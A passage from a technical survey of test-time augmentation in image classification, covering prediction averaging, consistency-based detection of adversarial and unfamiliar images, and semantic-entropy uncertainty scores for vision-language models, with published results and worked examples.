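$$\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_i \epsilon_i\right)^2 \leq \frac{1}{m}\sum_i \epsilon_i^2$$

The squared error of the averaged prediction is never larger than the average squared error of the individual predictions, but it can be much larger than the error on the original image. Suppose the right probability for cat is 1, and the network gives 0.9 on the original and 0.5 on each of two augmented copies. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.25, which average 0.17. The mean prediction is 0.63, and its squared error is 0.13, which is less than 0.17 but about thirteen times the error on the original.

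Kimura also shows that if the errors average zero and are uncorrelated, averaging divides the squared error by $m$. Neither assumption is safe. All the copies come from one image and go through one network, so their errors tend to be similar. If each error has mean $b$ and variance $v$, and any two have correlation $\rho$, the expected squared error of the average is

$$b^2 + v\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right)$$

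With $b = 0$ and a correlation of 0.8, even 100 copies remove only about 20% of the error. Adding copies doesn't reduce the $b^2$ term. If an operation makes images look unfamiliar to the network, it may push every copy towards the same wrong answer, and adding copies then only moves the average closer to that answer. Averaging therefore helps only if the copies still look familiar to the network.

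Bai, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Can One-Shot Test-Time Data Augmentation Help with Generalization?*, give a condition for the simplest case, with two classes, one original and one copy. Let $e$ be the error rate on originals, $e_A$ the error rate on copies, and $d$ the share of images where the two labels differ. Their formula simplifies to

$$\text{change in error} = \frac{e_A - e}{2} - \frac{d}{4}$$

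If the network is wrong on 10% of originals and 20% of copies, averaging helps only if the two labels differ on more than 20% of images. Even this condition favours averaging, because the formula counts a tie as a quarter of an error. If a coin toss settled ties, the combined error would be the mean of the two rates, so any copy less accurate than the original would make predictions worse.

### Learned weights

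Shanmugam and colleagues studied which predicted labels averaging changes, using 30 copies of each image made by combining two flips, five crops and three scales. Averaging nearly always raised overall accuracy, but with a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, a little over a third of the labels it changed ended up wrong.

Cropping caused many of these mistakes. Crops favour small or off-centre objects, so the prediction for a picture labelled "palace" became "dome". In Flowers-102, a set of flower photographs, crops helped the network recognise roses, probably because the petal texture survives. The network became worse at recognising bougainvilleas with crops, which can cut off the white stamens.

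The researchers therefore replaced the simple average with learned weights, using either one weight for each copy or one for each combination of copy and class. They fitted the weights on 40% of the test images, used another 10% to choose between the two versions, and measured accuracy on the remaining 50%.

| Images and network | Original only | Average of the logits | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
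| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 69.4% | 71.0% | 71.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 75.8% | 76.9% | 76.8% |
| Flowers-102, MobileNetV2 | 90.3% | 90.5% | 92.6% |
| STL-10, small network | 77.9% | 78.6% | 78.5% |

Learned weights clearly beat the average only on the flowers, and they don't always improve on the original. With a larger set of 128 copies on CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 74.4% to 73.4% with the average and 73.2% with learned weights.

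The weights show which copies were useful. On ImageNet, the copies enlarged by 10% got a weight of zero. In the larger set, crops, shifts and blur got high weights, while changes of brightness and contrast got none. The networks had trained with flips and crops but not with blur, so an operation can be useful at test time even if it wasn't used in training. Kimura's analysis, by contrast, leads to the recommendation to use the same operations in both.

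Later work on CT scans found a different benefit, better calibration. Le, Paschali and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Calibration of Black-Box Radiology AI Using Test-Time Augmentation*, combined predictions on 18 altered copies of each scan to detect blood clots in the lungs. Calibration error, the average gap between the predicted probabilities and how often the condition was present, was 0.239 without the copies, 0.161 with equal weights and 0.159 with Shanmugam and colleagues' weights. Blending a weighted average with the prediction on the original scan lowered it to 0.109. Taking the highest probability for each class raised it to 0.336.

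Averaging made the probabilities more realistic but did not improve the AUROC for telling scans with clots from scans without them. With Shanmugam and colleagues' weights, the AUROC fell from 0.651 to 0.635.

### Up to 100 copies of a small image

Medeiros tested averaging on three sets from MedMNIST, the collection that also includes the retinal scans. The sets show blood cells in eight classes, skin lesions in seven, and large-bowel tissue in nine, all shrunk to 28×28 pixels (Shehu, Flomo and colleagues, 2026, *Promise and Limits of Cross-Architecture Knowledge Distillation for Lightweight Medical Vision Transformers*). Medeiros ran four networks, with between 21,000 and 11 million parameters, on up to 100 altered copies of each image.

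Accuracy fell in 11 of the 12 pairings of network and dataset. The largest drop was for a ResNet-18 on the tissue images, from 87.0% on the originals to 55.4% with 50 copies. That is a net loss of about 2,270 correct labels on a test set of 7,180 images.

For comparison, Shehu and colleagues' ResNet-18 was 90.6% accurate on the same tissue images, and still 70.2% accurate under the harshest level of eleven artificial corruptions, including noise, blur and bubbles. The comparison is rough because their network had trained on flipped, cropped and recoloured images. Even so, averaging predictions over copies altered in ways meant to be harmless seems to have reduced accuracy more than deliberately corrupting the images did.

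The only improvement was 1.6 points, or about 32 of 2,005 test images, for the ResNet-18 on skin lesions. Shehu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on this set four times, and the 95% interval for its average accuracy was ±2.3 points, so another training run might not show the same gain.

Accuracy is also a poor measure of performance on this set, because always answering "mole" would be right 67% of the time. When Shehu and colleagues corrected their own small network for class frequencies, its accuracy fell by 4.8 points but its average recall over the seven classes rose by 13.2 points. Averaging could raise accuracy by moving uncertain images towards the most common class, which would not help detect melanoma.

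Medeiros describes the effect of extra copies inconsistently, stating in the abstract that the harm grows with more copies but reporting in the results that accuracy drops sharply with the first few and then partly recovers. The pattern in the results fits the formula for averaged errors. The first altered copies bring in the shared error $b$, and further copies reduce only the random part, so accuracy stays below its starting point.

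Other medical studies report milder effects. In *AI-driven diagnosis of mpox using deep learning models*, sixteen copies raised the F1-score, which combines precision and recall, by 0.009 for a group of networks and lowered it by 0.004 for one transformer. *Explainable CNN–Radiomics Fusion and Ensemble Learning for Multimodal Lesion Classification* found that five copies of dental X-rays raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 78.1% to 81.2% but lowered another network's from 61.9% to 57.5%. Test-time augmentation doesn't always make predictions on tissue images worse either, as the histology study in the first section found a small gain from flips and quarter-turns.

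An engineer can check in advance whether averaging makes predictions worse, given labelled images that resemble those the network will process in use. *A Calibrated Deep Learning Framework Integrating Spatial Annotations and Clinical Metadata*, a study of bone lesions, used held-out validation images to compare a single run with an average over four versions of each image, then ran the final test with whichever did better.

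### Rules, operations and the original image

Medeiros varied three parts of the procedure to see which mattered. Changing the combining rule made hardly any difference. The rules give different answers when the predictions for the copies disagree in particular ways, as in the cat, fox and dog example, but no rule can recover the right label if the network confidently gives most copies the same wrong one.

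Brightness changes and blur did less harm than geometric changes. The ImageNet weights were nearly the reverse, with crops and shifts among the most useful copies. The ImageNet networks had trained on random crops of much larger photographs. A 28×28 image has little detail, and a crop or rotation changes much of it.

Including the original in the average helped mainly when there were few copies. The original has a fifth of the total weight with four copies, but about 1% with 100. Bai and colleagues avoid this dilution by giving the original half the weight, however many copies they add.

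### Batch normalisation

Medeiros blames a mismatch between the altered copies and the training images, made worse by batch normalisation. Many networks use this step to keep their internal signals in a steady range. For each feature, the network subtracts a mean $\mu$ and divides by a standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\hat{a} = \frac{a - \mu}{\sigma}$$

*Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) explains that during training, the network computes the two numbers from the current batch of images. Afterwards it uses stored values, estimated over the whole training set, so that the result for one image doesn't depend on the others in its batch.

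Suppose a feature has a stored mean of 2.0 and a stored standard deviation of 0.5. On ordinary images, the normalised feature averages zero. If rotated copies raise the feature's mean to 3.0, the normalised feature averages (3.0 − 2.0)/0.5 = 2, and every later layer receives values outside its usual range. Because the shift is the same for all rotated copies, averaging their predictions doesn't remove it.

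Re-estimating the mean and standard deviation on the new images would bring the average back to zero without labels. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) tested such a correction on corrupted photographs with 25 kinds of network, and it often reduced the corruption error by around 10 points.

Two of Medeiros's own results suggest that this is not the main cause. Networks without batch normalisation also lost accuracy, and re-estimating the statistics helped on only one dataset. Shehu and colleagues' data also count against it. Their small network uses group normalisation, which has no stored statistics, yet under corruption it kept about the same share of its normal accuracy on the tissue images as a ResNet-18 (87.5% against 87.3%). On blood cells the small network held up better, with an accuracy of 75.6% against 72.5%, but the two networks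 differ in many other ways.

Batch normalisation may therefore have made the loss worse in some pairings, but the results fit better with the broader explanation that the copies no longer resembled the training images. A direct test would train two otherwise identical networks, one with the test-time operations applied to its training images and one without, and compare how much averaging worsens each network's predictions.

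### Familiar images that look unfamiliar

An operation that confuses the network on familiar images will cause false alarms in a consistency detector. On the tissue images, accuracy fell by 31.6 points, so the averaged label must have differed from the original label on at least 31.6% of the images, all of which belonged to classes the network knew.

A detector that flagged every such label change would reject nearly a third of familiar images. To accept 95% of familiar images, it would have to accept at least 26.6% of all familiar images despite a changed label. Calibration like iDECODe's would limit false alarms, but the detector would then tolerate the same instability in unfamiliar images. It could still work if unfamiliar images were far less stable, but Medeiros's accuracy figures don't measure that.

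Cohen, Goldshlager and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Anomaly Detection Using Unsupervised Diverse Test-Time Augmentation*, measured the effect on detection using tables of numerical records instead of images. They trained a network to reproduce normal records and used its reproduction error as the anomaly score. Averaging this score over copies of each record with random noise added lowered the AUROC on all eight datasets. It fell from 0.815 to 0.554 on mammography records, and from 0.721 to 0.406, which is worse than guessing, on seismic records. The researchers suggest this happened because the noisy copies of normal records no longer looked normal.

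With copies built from each record's nearest neighbours instead, the best version slightly beat the score without copies on every dataset, reaching 0.840 on mammography. Most of these gains were smaller than the variation between test splits, so the choice of copies did far more to avoid making detection worse than to improve it.

### Choosing one orientation

Lindner, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring*, use novelty scores to avoid averaging over strange copies. For a rotated object, their method works as follows:

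1. Turn the image to 17 equally spaced angles.
2. Compute a novelty score for each version. The best one for this task measures how far the network's internal representation of the image lies from those of training images in the predicted class.
3. Keep the version that looks most familiar, and use its label.

A ResNet-50 classified ImageNet objects that had been rotated and placed on new backgrounds. It was 48.0% accurate on the images as given, 54.9% when averaging over 16 rotations, and 60.7% when a search chose the orientation. The same search reached only 48.3% with a novelty score computed from the logits, so the method depends heavily on the score.

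The search lowers accuracy on images that are already upright, because it sometimes finds a wrong orientation that scores as more familiar. Lindner and colleagues therefore search only if the image's novelty score exceeds a threshold, and accept the result only if the score falls. This keeps most of the accuracy on upright images but leaves some rotated ones uncorrected.

The most familiar orientation is not always the right one. An upside-down 6, for example, looks like a 9. Blood cells and tissue samples have no upright position. The paper doesn't test the method on medical images.

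Retraining is better when it is possible. On handwritten characters that had been rotated, sheared and rescaled, a network trained on such changes was 82.1% accurate, while an ordinary network using the search was 56.1% accurate.

The search also can't replace a novelty detector. It looks for the version of an image with the lowest novelty score, so it would turn a street sign to whatever angle looked most like one of the training classes. A system that has to reject street signs should score the image before the search begins. Lindner and colleagues also found that the score settings that worked well for separating altered characters from normal ones were not the best for choosing an orientation.

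## Images altered by an attacker

Kalita and Singh found that altered copies add information to ordinary confidence when random noise has inflated that confidence. An attacker can inflate it on purpose. An adversarial image is an ordinary picture with a small change computed to make a network mislabel it, and people usually can't see the difference. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, reduced the accuracy of five ImageNet classifiers from 69–77% to 6–7% without changing any colour value by more than 2 steps out of 255.

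Networks often give wrong answers to these images with high confidence. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) reports that average confidence on CIFAR-10 was 98% for one kind of attack and 92% for ordinary test images. A confidence threshold would therefore let many of these attacks through.

### Why the change should be fragile

Random noise as large as the attacker's change rarely does much harm, so the attacker has to search for one of the few patterns that do. The search uses one exact image, and Roth and colleagues conjecture that the resulting pattern is overfitted to that image. If so, adding a little noise or blur should partly undo the attack.

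Roth and colleagues found that attacked CIFAR-10 images were slightly farther from the nearest class boundary than ordinary ones, at an average distance of 0.37 against 0.27. This counts against the simpler explanation that attacked images lie just across a boundary, where any small change could move them back.

An attacked image is still about thirteen times closer to its own original than to any other picture in the dataset. Attacked images differ from others in how the network's output changes under noise, because noise raises the probability of the original class faster than that of any other. It rarely raises it enough to make the original class the predicted label, so a check that only counts label changes under noise would miss many attacks.

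### Feature squeezing

Xu and colleagues compare the network's output before and after simplifying the image. They call the simplifications squeezers, and they use three kinds.

- Reducing the number of brightness levels. With 16 levels, the computer multiplies each pixel value by 15, rounds it and divides by 15 again. A value of 0.40 and one that an attacker has raised to 0.43 both become 0.40.
- Median smoothing, which replaces each pixel with the middle value in a small window around it. This removes isolated bright or dark pixels and keeps most edges.
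- Non-local smoothing, which replaces each patch with an average of similar patches from elsewhere in the picture.

The check then works as follows:

1. Run the network on the original and on each squeezed copy.
2. For each copy, add up the absolute differences between its class probabilities and the original's. Suppose an attacked cat gets 0.01 for cat, 0.98 for fox and 0.01 for dog, and its smoothed copy gets 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. The score is 0.79 + 0.83 + 0.04 = 1.66, where the maximum is 2.
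3. Keep the largest score over the copies.
4. Flag the image if this score is above a threshold that no more than 5% of ordinary images exceed.

Taking the largest score makes sense because the squeezers undo different attacks. On handwritten digits, reducing the image to pure black and white detected at least 98% of the attacks that spread small changes over the whole image. It detected only about 56% of one kind of attack that changes a few pixels drastically, but median smoothing over 3×3 pixels detected at least 89% of those.

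Xu and colleagues tested the consistency check against eleven attacks, none of them designed with the check in mind. The detection rates cover only the altered images that changed the network's label.

| Images | Attacks detected | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.2% | 4.0% | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.5% | 4.9% | 0.957 |
| ImageNet | 85.9% | 8.3% | 0.942 |

Detection rates for some attacks were below these averages. The check caught only 21% of successful examples of one early, simple attack on CIFAR-10 and 43% on ImageNet. Xu and colleagues suspect that this attack makes larger changes than their squeezers can undo. They also chose each combination of squeezers by its results on the same attacks, so the rates may overstate how well the check would detect a new attack.

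Squeezing disturbs ordinary photographs more than ordinary digits. On digits, 5% of ordinary images scored above the threshold of 0.003. On CIFAR-10, 5% scored above the threshold of 1.14, more than half the maximum, and median smoothing with the smallest window lowered accuracy from 94.8% to 89.3%. A small attack on a photograph can therefore go undetected, because some ordinary images change almost as much.

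### The noise test

Roth and colleagues measure how noise moves the logits, whether or not the label changes. If the network labels an image $x$ as class $a$, and $b$ is any other class, the quantity of interest is how far noise $\eta$ shifts the gap between them in favour of $b$:

$$g_{ab} = \big(z_b(x+\eta) - z_a(x+\eta)\big) - \big(z_b(x) - z_a(x)\big)$$

The test has four steps:

1. Add noise to ordinary training images, and record the mean and standard deviation of $g_{ab}$ for every pair of classes. Some pairs drift more than others even without an attack.
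2. Add noise to the new image several times and average the shift towards each class $b$. Subtract the recorded mean and divide by the recorded standard deviation.
3. Flag the image if the result exceeds the threshold for any class. The thresholds allow about 1% false alarms.
4. Take the class that exceeds its threshold by the most as a guess at the original label.

Suppose an attacked photograph of a cat has logits of 1.0 for cat, 6.0 for fox and 0 for dog, so the network labels it fox with 0.99 confidence. A noisy copy has logits of 2.5, 4.5 and 0. The labels agree, but the gap between the fox and cat logits has shifted by 3 towards cat. If ordinary fox photographs shift by 0.2 on average with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standardised shift is 5.6, and the test flags the image as a probable cat.

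The test detected 94% to 99% of attacked images on three CIFAR-10 networks and more than 99% on five ImageNet networks, with false alarms below 2%. The attackers in these experiments were unaware of the test. Roth and colleagues also trained a small classifier on the shifts to restore the original labels. With it, their most accurate CIFAR-10 network labelled 92.7% of attacked images correctly instead of 2.6%, and its accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0.2 percentage points.

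Roth and colleagues compared their test with feature squeezing. Their test detected 99% of one family of attacks on CIFAR-10, while Xu and colleagues had detected 55% with feature squeezing, though on different networks. Feature squeezing did slightly better on another attack.

Other results for the noise test are much worse. Kaur and colleagues list AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.76, taken from an earlier paper, for the test on four attacks and two CIFAR-10 networks. The networks and attack settings differ from those of Roth and colleagues, and the test may not transfer well because it relies on thresholds fitted for every pair of classes. The published figures don't show which difference matters.

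Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, found a similar one-way shift in CLIP, a network trained on pictures and captions. They compare CLIP's internal representation of an image with its representations of the mirror image and four rotated copies. The shifts from the original to the copies point in scattered directions for ordinary images but in much the same direction for attacked ones. They measure this agreement by averaging the cosine of the angle between each shift and the mean shift. The average is 1 if all five shifts point the same way and about 0.45 if they are equally long and at right angles to one another. If it exceeds 0.85, they move the image's representation along the shared direction before classifying it.

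Using the direction of the shift to correct CLIP's predictions raised its average accuracy on attacked images across 13 datasets from 0.1% to 80.9%. Averaging the predictions over nine copies reached only 8.6%. But CLIP labels only 62.6% of the unattacked images correctly, so after correction it did better on attacked images than on ordinary ones. Su and Balogh attribute part of their success to a flaw in attacks that seek any wrong label. These attacks use the right label to push the image away from it, so the direction of the push probably reveals that label, even for images that CLIP would otherwise have got wrong.

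### Comparing an image with its mirror image

Bahat and colleagues use the simplest of the three checks, rejecting an image if its flip divergence, the score from the 2018 detector, is too high. They also tried a gamma change and a 5% zoom in place of the flip. The table gives the AUROC for separating ordinary images from attacked ones when the attacker doesn't know about the check.

| Operation | CIFAR-10, basic network | CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | ImageNet |
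|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | 0.936 | 0.976 | 0.966 |
| Gamma correction | 0.906 | 0.954 | 0.941 |
| Zoom | 0.932 | 0.974 | 0.964 |

Combining several operations worked about as well as using one. The flip divergence was much better at detecting attacks than at detecting the network's own mistakes, where it scored at most 0.852 on the same ImageNet classifier.

When the attacker tried to make the network more confident in its mistake, detection based on confidence alone fell to chance level or below, while the flip check on ImageNet still scored close to 1. This is strong evidence that consistency adds information under such attacks, because the network's output on the attacked image alone is misleading.

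### Larger attacks in the 2026 test

Kalita and Singh had predicted that consistency would beat confidence on attacked images. They tested this on their fourteen natively trained CIFAR-10 networks, with 500 images per run and changes of up to 2, 4 or 8 steps out of 255. The attacks were not designed to evade any detector.

| Score (AUROC) | Up to 2 steps | Up to 4 steps | Up to 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
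| Confidence | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Combined consistency score | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Label stability | 0.761 | 0.774 | 0.709 |
| Combined score, noise only | 0.583 | 0.224 | 0.061 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.723 | 0.800 | 0.875 |
| Feature drift | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

The prediction held in all 42 runs at every attack size. The AUROC of confidence is far below 0.5 because the network is more confident on attacked images than on ordinary ones. It is 0.023 on the largest attacks, so a detector that rejected the most confident images would reach 0.977. That detector would still be poor, because its false alarms would fall on the images the network usually labels best, and an attacker could evade it by making images that the network labels with ordinary confidence.

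Consistency became less useful as the attacks got larger, probably because a larger change gives the wrong class a wider margin, which mild operations can't overcome. The effect was most extreme for the score based on noise alone, where attacked images at 8 steps were more stable under light noise than ordinary ones. Roth and colleagues also use noise, but they look for changes in the logits, which can be large even when the predicted class stays the same.

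Feature drift doesn't depend on a change of label either. It was the best score at every size, although confidence had beaten it on house numbers and CIFAR-100.

iDECODe did even better in a separate experiment. With five alterations per image, Kaur and colleagues report AUROCs from 0.950 to 0.966 on the four attacks and two CIFAR-10 classifiers, and with one alteration from 0.903 to 0.931. They trained it without any attacked images. Kaur and colleagues also list three detectors trained on examples of one simple attack. Two of them recognised that attack almost perfectly, with AUROCs of at least 0.98, but one of these two fell below 0.80 on the two more elaborate attacks. iDECODe's results on the four were nearly equal.

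Those attacks targeted the classifiers, but iDECODe computes its score with a separate network that predicts transformations. The experiment therefore doesn't test an attacker who tries to fool both.

### When the attacker knows about the check

Bahat and colleagues report that Carlini and Wagner tested ten detection methods in 2017 and found that most worked well against attackers who did not know about the detector but failed easily against those who did.

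Bahat and colleagues ran such a test on ImageNet against attackers who wanted one particular wrong label, using a threshold that gave 1% false alarms. The sharpened version of their check divides the logits by about 0.15 before softmax, which magnifies small differences between the top few classes. Suppose two classes have logits of 3.0 and 2.5 on the original image and 2.8 and 2.6 on its mirror image. Dividing by 0.12 raises the divergence between the two predictions from 0.011 to 0.12.

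| Attacker and check | Attacks that evaded it | Average distortion (scale of 0 to 255) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware, flip | 2% | 0.75 |
| Informed, zoom | 97% | 1.71 |
| Informed, flip | 100% | 1.64 |
| Informed, half-pixel shift | 93% | 1.20 |
| Informed, zoom, sharpened | 55% | 6.84 |
| Informed, flip, sharpened | 53% | 7.54 |
| Informed, half-pixel shift, sharpened | 84% | 4.17 |

The default check was almost useless against an attacker who knew about it and could evade it with changes that people still couldn't see. The sharpened flip check stopped nearly half of these attacks. The rest succeeded only by distorting the image about ten times as much as an unaware attacker would, which made the changes visible. The protection was weaker when the attacker would accept any wrong label, because the average distortion was then only 1.4, which people could not easily see.

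Feature squeezing has a similar record, though Xu and colleagues tested informed attackers only on handwritten digits, where the check works best. Another group had evaded an earlier version on every image. Against the final version, informed attackers succeeded on 68% of images when they could change pixels by any amount, but many of the altered images were unrecognisable. When no pixel could change by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, they succeeded on 1%. Xu and colleagues then varied the black-and-white cutoff at random, which lowered the success rate for unlimited changes from 68% to 17%. Attackers who allowed for the randomness raised it to 46%.

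The noise test detected 71% to 81% of informed attacks on the three CIFAR-10 networks, with 3% to 5% false alarms. The networks labelled about 56% of the attacked images correctly with Roth and colleagues' correction, and 3% to 15% without it.

On four of their networks, Kalita and Singh varied how much weight the attacker gave to staying stable under the six operations. The last two columns show how well each score separated right from wrong labels among the attacked images.

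| Limit | Weight on stability | Attack success | Detection (AUROC) | Errors, consistency (AUROC) | Errors, confidence (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 steps | None | 98% | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 4 steps | Moderate | 70% | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| 4 steps | High | 6% | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| 8 steps | None | 100% | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| 8 steps | Moderate | 86% | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| 8 steps | High | 9% | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.43 |

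Detection fell from 0.81 to 0.09, but the attack's success rate also fell, from 98% to 6%. Most of the images that escaped detection had kept their original label, so missing them did little harm. Consistency still identified the wrong labels among the attacked images well.

The rows with moderate weight are more worrying. At 8 steps the attack still changed 86% of the labels, and detection fell to 0.67, too low for a useful filter. Kalita and Singh tested only one kind of informed attack and say that stronger ones may avoid the trade-off between fooling the network and staying stable. They do not claim that their score protects a system.

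### A familiar picture with the wrong label

A photograph of a cat that an attacker has altered still shows a cat, so it is in-distribution by the same definition that includes a blurry dog. A novelty detector should accept it, but an attack detector should reject it. They should do the reverse for an ordinary photograph of a street sign.

The right response also differs. If a network does not recognise street signs, an engineer can add a class for them and retrain it. After an attack, the engineer may want to restore the original label or find out who sent the image. Xu and colleagues note that detecting even failed attacks would help an online service identify hostile users, although their check flagged only 20% to 25% of those attacks.

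A score that detects unfamiliar classes well may detect attacked images poorly, and vice versa. In Kalita and Singh's tests, the consistency score from noisy copies beat confidence on house numbers but was one of the weakest scores on attacked images. By contrast, iDECODe with five alterations reached at least 0.95 on attacked CIFAR-10 images but only 0.780 on CIFAR-100, whose classes are new to the network. A person would find the attacked images much more ordinary than the new classes, so the detector probably responds more to faint pixel patterns than to what the picture shows.

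*AEGIS* (2026), which proposes a detector for images from vision sensors, makes the related criticism that most transformation-based detectors measure a few kinds of instability and don't reason about the content of the scene, so they are less able to catch an alteration that fits it.

A stable label does not prove that an image is genuine, either. Some informed attacks changed the label and kept it stable on the altered copies. Bahat and colleagues point out that an attacker can evade any detector by replacing the picture with a natural photograph of another class. A person would notice the replacement, but the network would probably give every copy of the new picture the same, correct label, so comparing the copies would not reveal the replacement.

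## Vision-language models asked again about an altered image

Vision-language models take a picture and a question and write the answer in ordinary words. CLIP, the network in most of the CoVer experiments, chose from a list of class names, but these models don't need one. A model shown a street sign can answer "a street sign" or reply that the picture is too dark to read, and a classifier whose only classes are cat, fox and dog can't give either answer.

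Consistency is harder to measure when a model answers in free text, because the wording can change while the answer stays the same. A model might answer "a pouch" for a photograph and "this is a pouch" for a blurred copy. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of France and gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if these count as three different answers, but 0.33 if the first two count as one.

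### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compute it in three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times. It picks each word at random according to its probabilities, so the answers can differ even though the input doesn't.
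2. Group the answers that mean the same. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a second language model judges.
3. Compute $-\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$, where $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$.

This simpler version is for models whose word probabilities are not available. The main version also uses those probabilities and performs about as well.

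If seven of ten answers mean "pouch", two mean "bag" and one means "hat", the three terms are 0.250, 0.322 and 0.230. Their sum, the semantic entropy, is 0.80 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Ten answers with the same meaning would give 0, and ten different meanings would give 2.30.

On text questions, semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning, detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790 over 30 combinations of model and task. Entropy without this grouping averaged 0.691. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect arbitrary errors, which change from one run to the next, and say it doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong. The grouping can also fail, as when it separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" although the difference hardly mattered for the question.

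### Adding noise to the picture

Semantic entropy relies on the model's own randomness and does not change the input. Huy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Visual Semantic Entropy* that this is not enough for pictures. In their example, a model mistakes a bag for a pouch every time it sees the original photograph. When noise is added to the photograph, the model's answers vary between "pouch", "bag" and "pocket".

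Their method adds mild random noise to the picture ten times, asks the same question about each copy and groups the answers by meaning. It then picks the most typical answer from each group and computes

$$u = \sum_{k \neq l} w_k w_l \, d(p_k, p_l)$$

where $w_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, $p_k$ is its typical answer, and $d$ is the distance in meaning between two answers. In the earlier example, suppose "pouch" and "bag" are 0.3 apart and "hat" is 0.9 from both. The score is then 0.25. If "bag" were also 0.9 from "pouch", the score would be 0.41, while the semantic entropy would stay at 0.80.

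Huy and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the AUROC for telling wrong answers from right ones on A-OKVQA, a set of picture questions requiring general knowledge. The word-probability score is the closest equivalent here to a classifier's confidence.

| Model | Average word probability | Semantic entropy | Best earlier method | Visual Semantic Entropy |
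|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.612 | 0.702 | 0.774 | 0.783 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.508 | 0.732 | 0.732 | 0.778 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.634 | 0.622 | 0.651 | 0.724 |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.556 | 0.746 | 0.772 | 0.798 |
| InternVL3.5 | 0.593 | 0.775 | 0.781 | 0.792 |

The new score is the best on every model, though with 1,145 questions, leads of about 0.01 could be due to chance. Confidence, which was hard to beat for image classifiers, does badly here. One likely reason is that word probabilities are also low when a model is split between two phrasings of the same answer.

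The method also led on two other general question sets and on two designed to mislead models. VILP, one of the misleading sets, asks questions whose wording suggests an answer that the picture contradicts. On VILP, the new score reached 0.650 with Qwen2.5-VL, against 0.535 for semantic entropy, but with Gemma 3 the lead was only 0.665 to 0.660.

In an ablation, adding noise to the images raised the AUROC of ordinary semantic entropy, with the same number of answers, from 0.702 to 0.761 on Qwen2.5-VL, from 0.732 to 0.775 on Gemma 3 and from 0.747 to 0.788 on Qwen3-VL. Altering the images therefore provided information about errors that repeated sampling did not. The results are less clear for SNNE, which averages the distances between all pairs of answers. In the ablation, its AUROC on Qwen2.5-VL was 0.700 without noise and 0.720 with it, but the main results list 0.744 without noise.

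### One small strength

An earlier method, VL-Uncertainty, rewords the question and alters the picture by increasing amounts. Huy and colleagues give two reasons for altering the picture at one small strength instead. First, a strongly altered picture is no longer close to the original, so a changed answer may reflect the alteration rather than ambiguity in the original. Second, the score counts all answers equally, so the answer for a heavily altered copy would count as much as the answer for a nearly unchanged one.

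The noise tested had standard deviations from 20 to 500. Noise of 20 worked best, and stronger noise did slightly worse. Since 20 was the weakest setting, the test can't show whether weaker noise would be better. It also doesn't compare a fixed strength with a rising one. If the pixel scale is the usual 0 to 255, noise of 500 would leave little of the picture, yet the AUROC fell only slightly. This suggests the score depends less on staying close to the original than the argument implies.

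The AUROC was 0.791 with noise only on the objects mentioned in the question or answer, and 0.752 with noise only on the rest of the picture. Huy and colleagues take the difference as evidence that the score reflects the content of the picture. But the AUROC was 0.711 without any noise and 0.783 with noise on the whole picture, so noise on the background alone gave more than half of that gain.

They have better evidence for keeping the wording of the question fixed. When they varied both the wording and the picture, groups of answers with the same meaning tended to come from one wording more than from one version of the picture. For Qwen2.5-VL on VILP, the most common wording accounted for 54% of the answers in a group on average, and the most common altered picture for 39%. A score that mixes both changes therefore mostly measures sensitivity to wording.

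Each question takes 11 runs of the model, plus a second model to group the answers. Vision-amplified semantic entropy, a related method that compares answers for original and altered medical images, needs at least 20 runs, according to *Deterministic Hallucination Detection in Medical VQA via Confidence-Evidence Bayesian Gain* (2026).

### Poor pictures and unclear questions

*VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether uncertainty scores respond to problems with the picture, the question or the fit between them. Its core is a set of photographs that blind people took and asked questions about. Annotators had recorded why people's answers to each question disagreed, and the researchers used these records to select 150 clean examples, 150 with a poor picture, 150 with an invalid or subjective question, and 122 in which the picture doesn't settle the question.

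The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing each kind of problem from the clean examples, first using semantic entropy and then using answer length.

| Model | Poor picture | Unclear question | Picture doesn't settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.77 / 0.87 | 0.84 / 0.86 | 0.81 / 0.75 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.81 / 0.76 | 0.83 / 0.71 | 0.75 / 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.67 / 0.78 | 0.79 / 0.70 | 0.66 / 0.66 |
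| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.82 / 0.50 | 0.85 / 0.65 | 0.77 / 0.70 |

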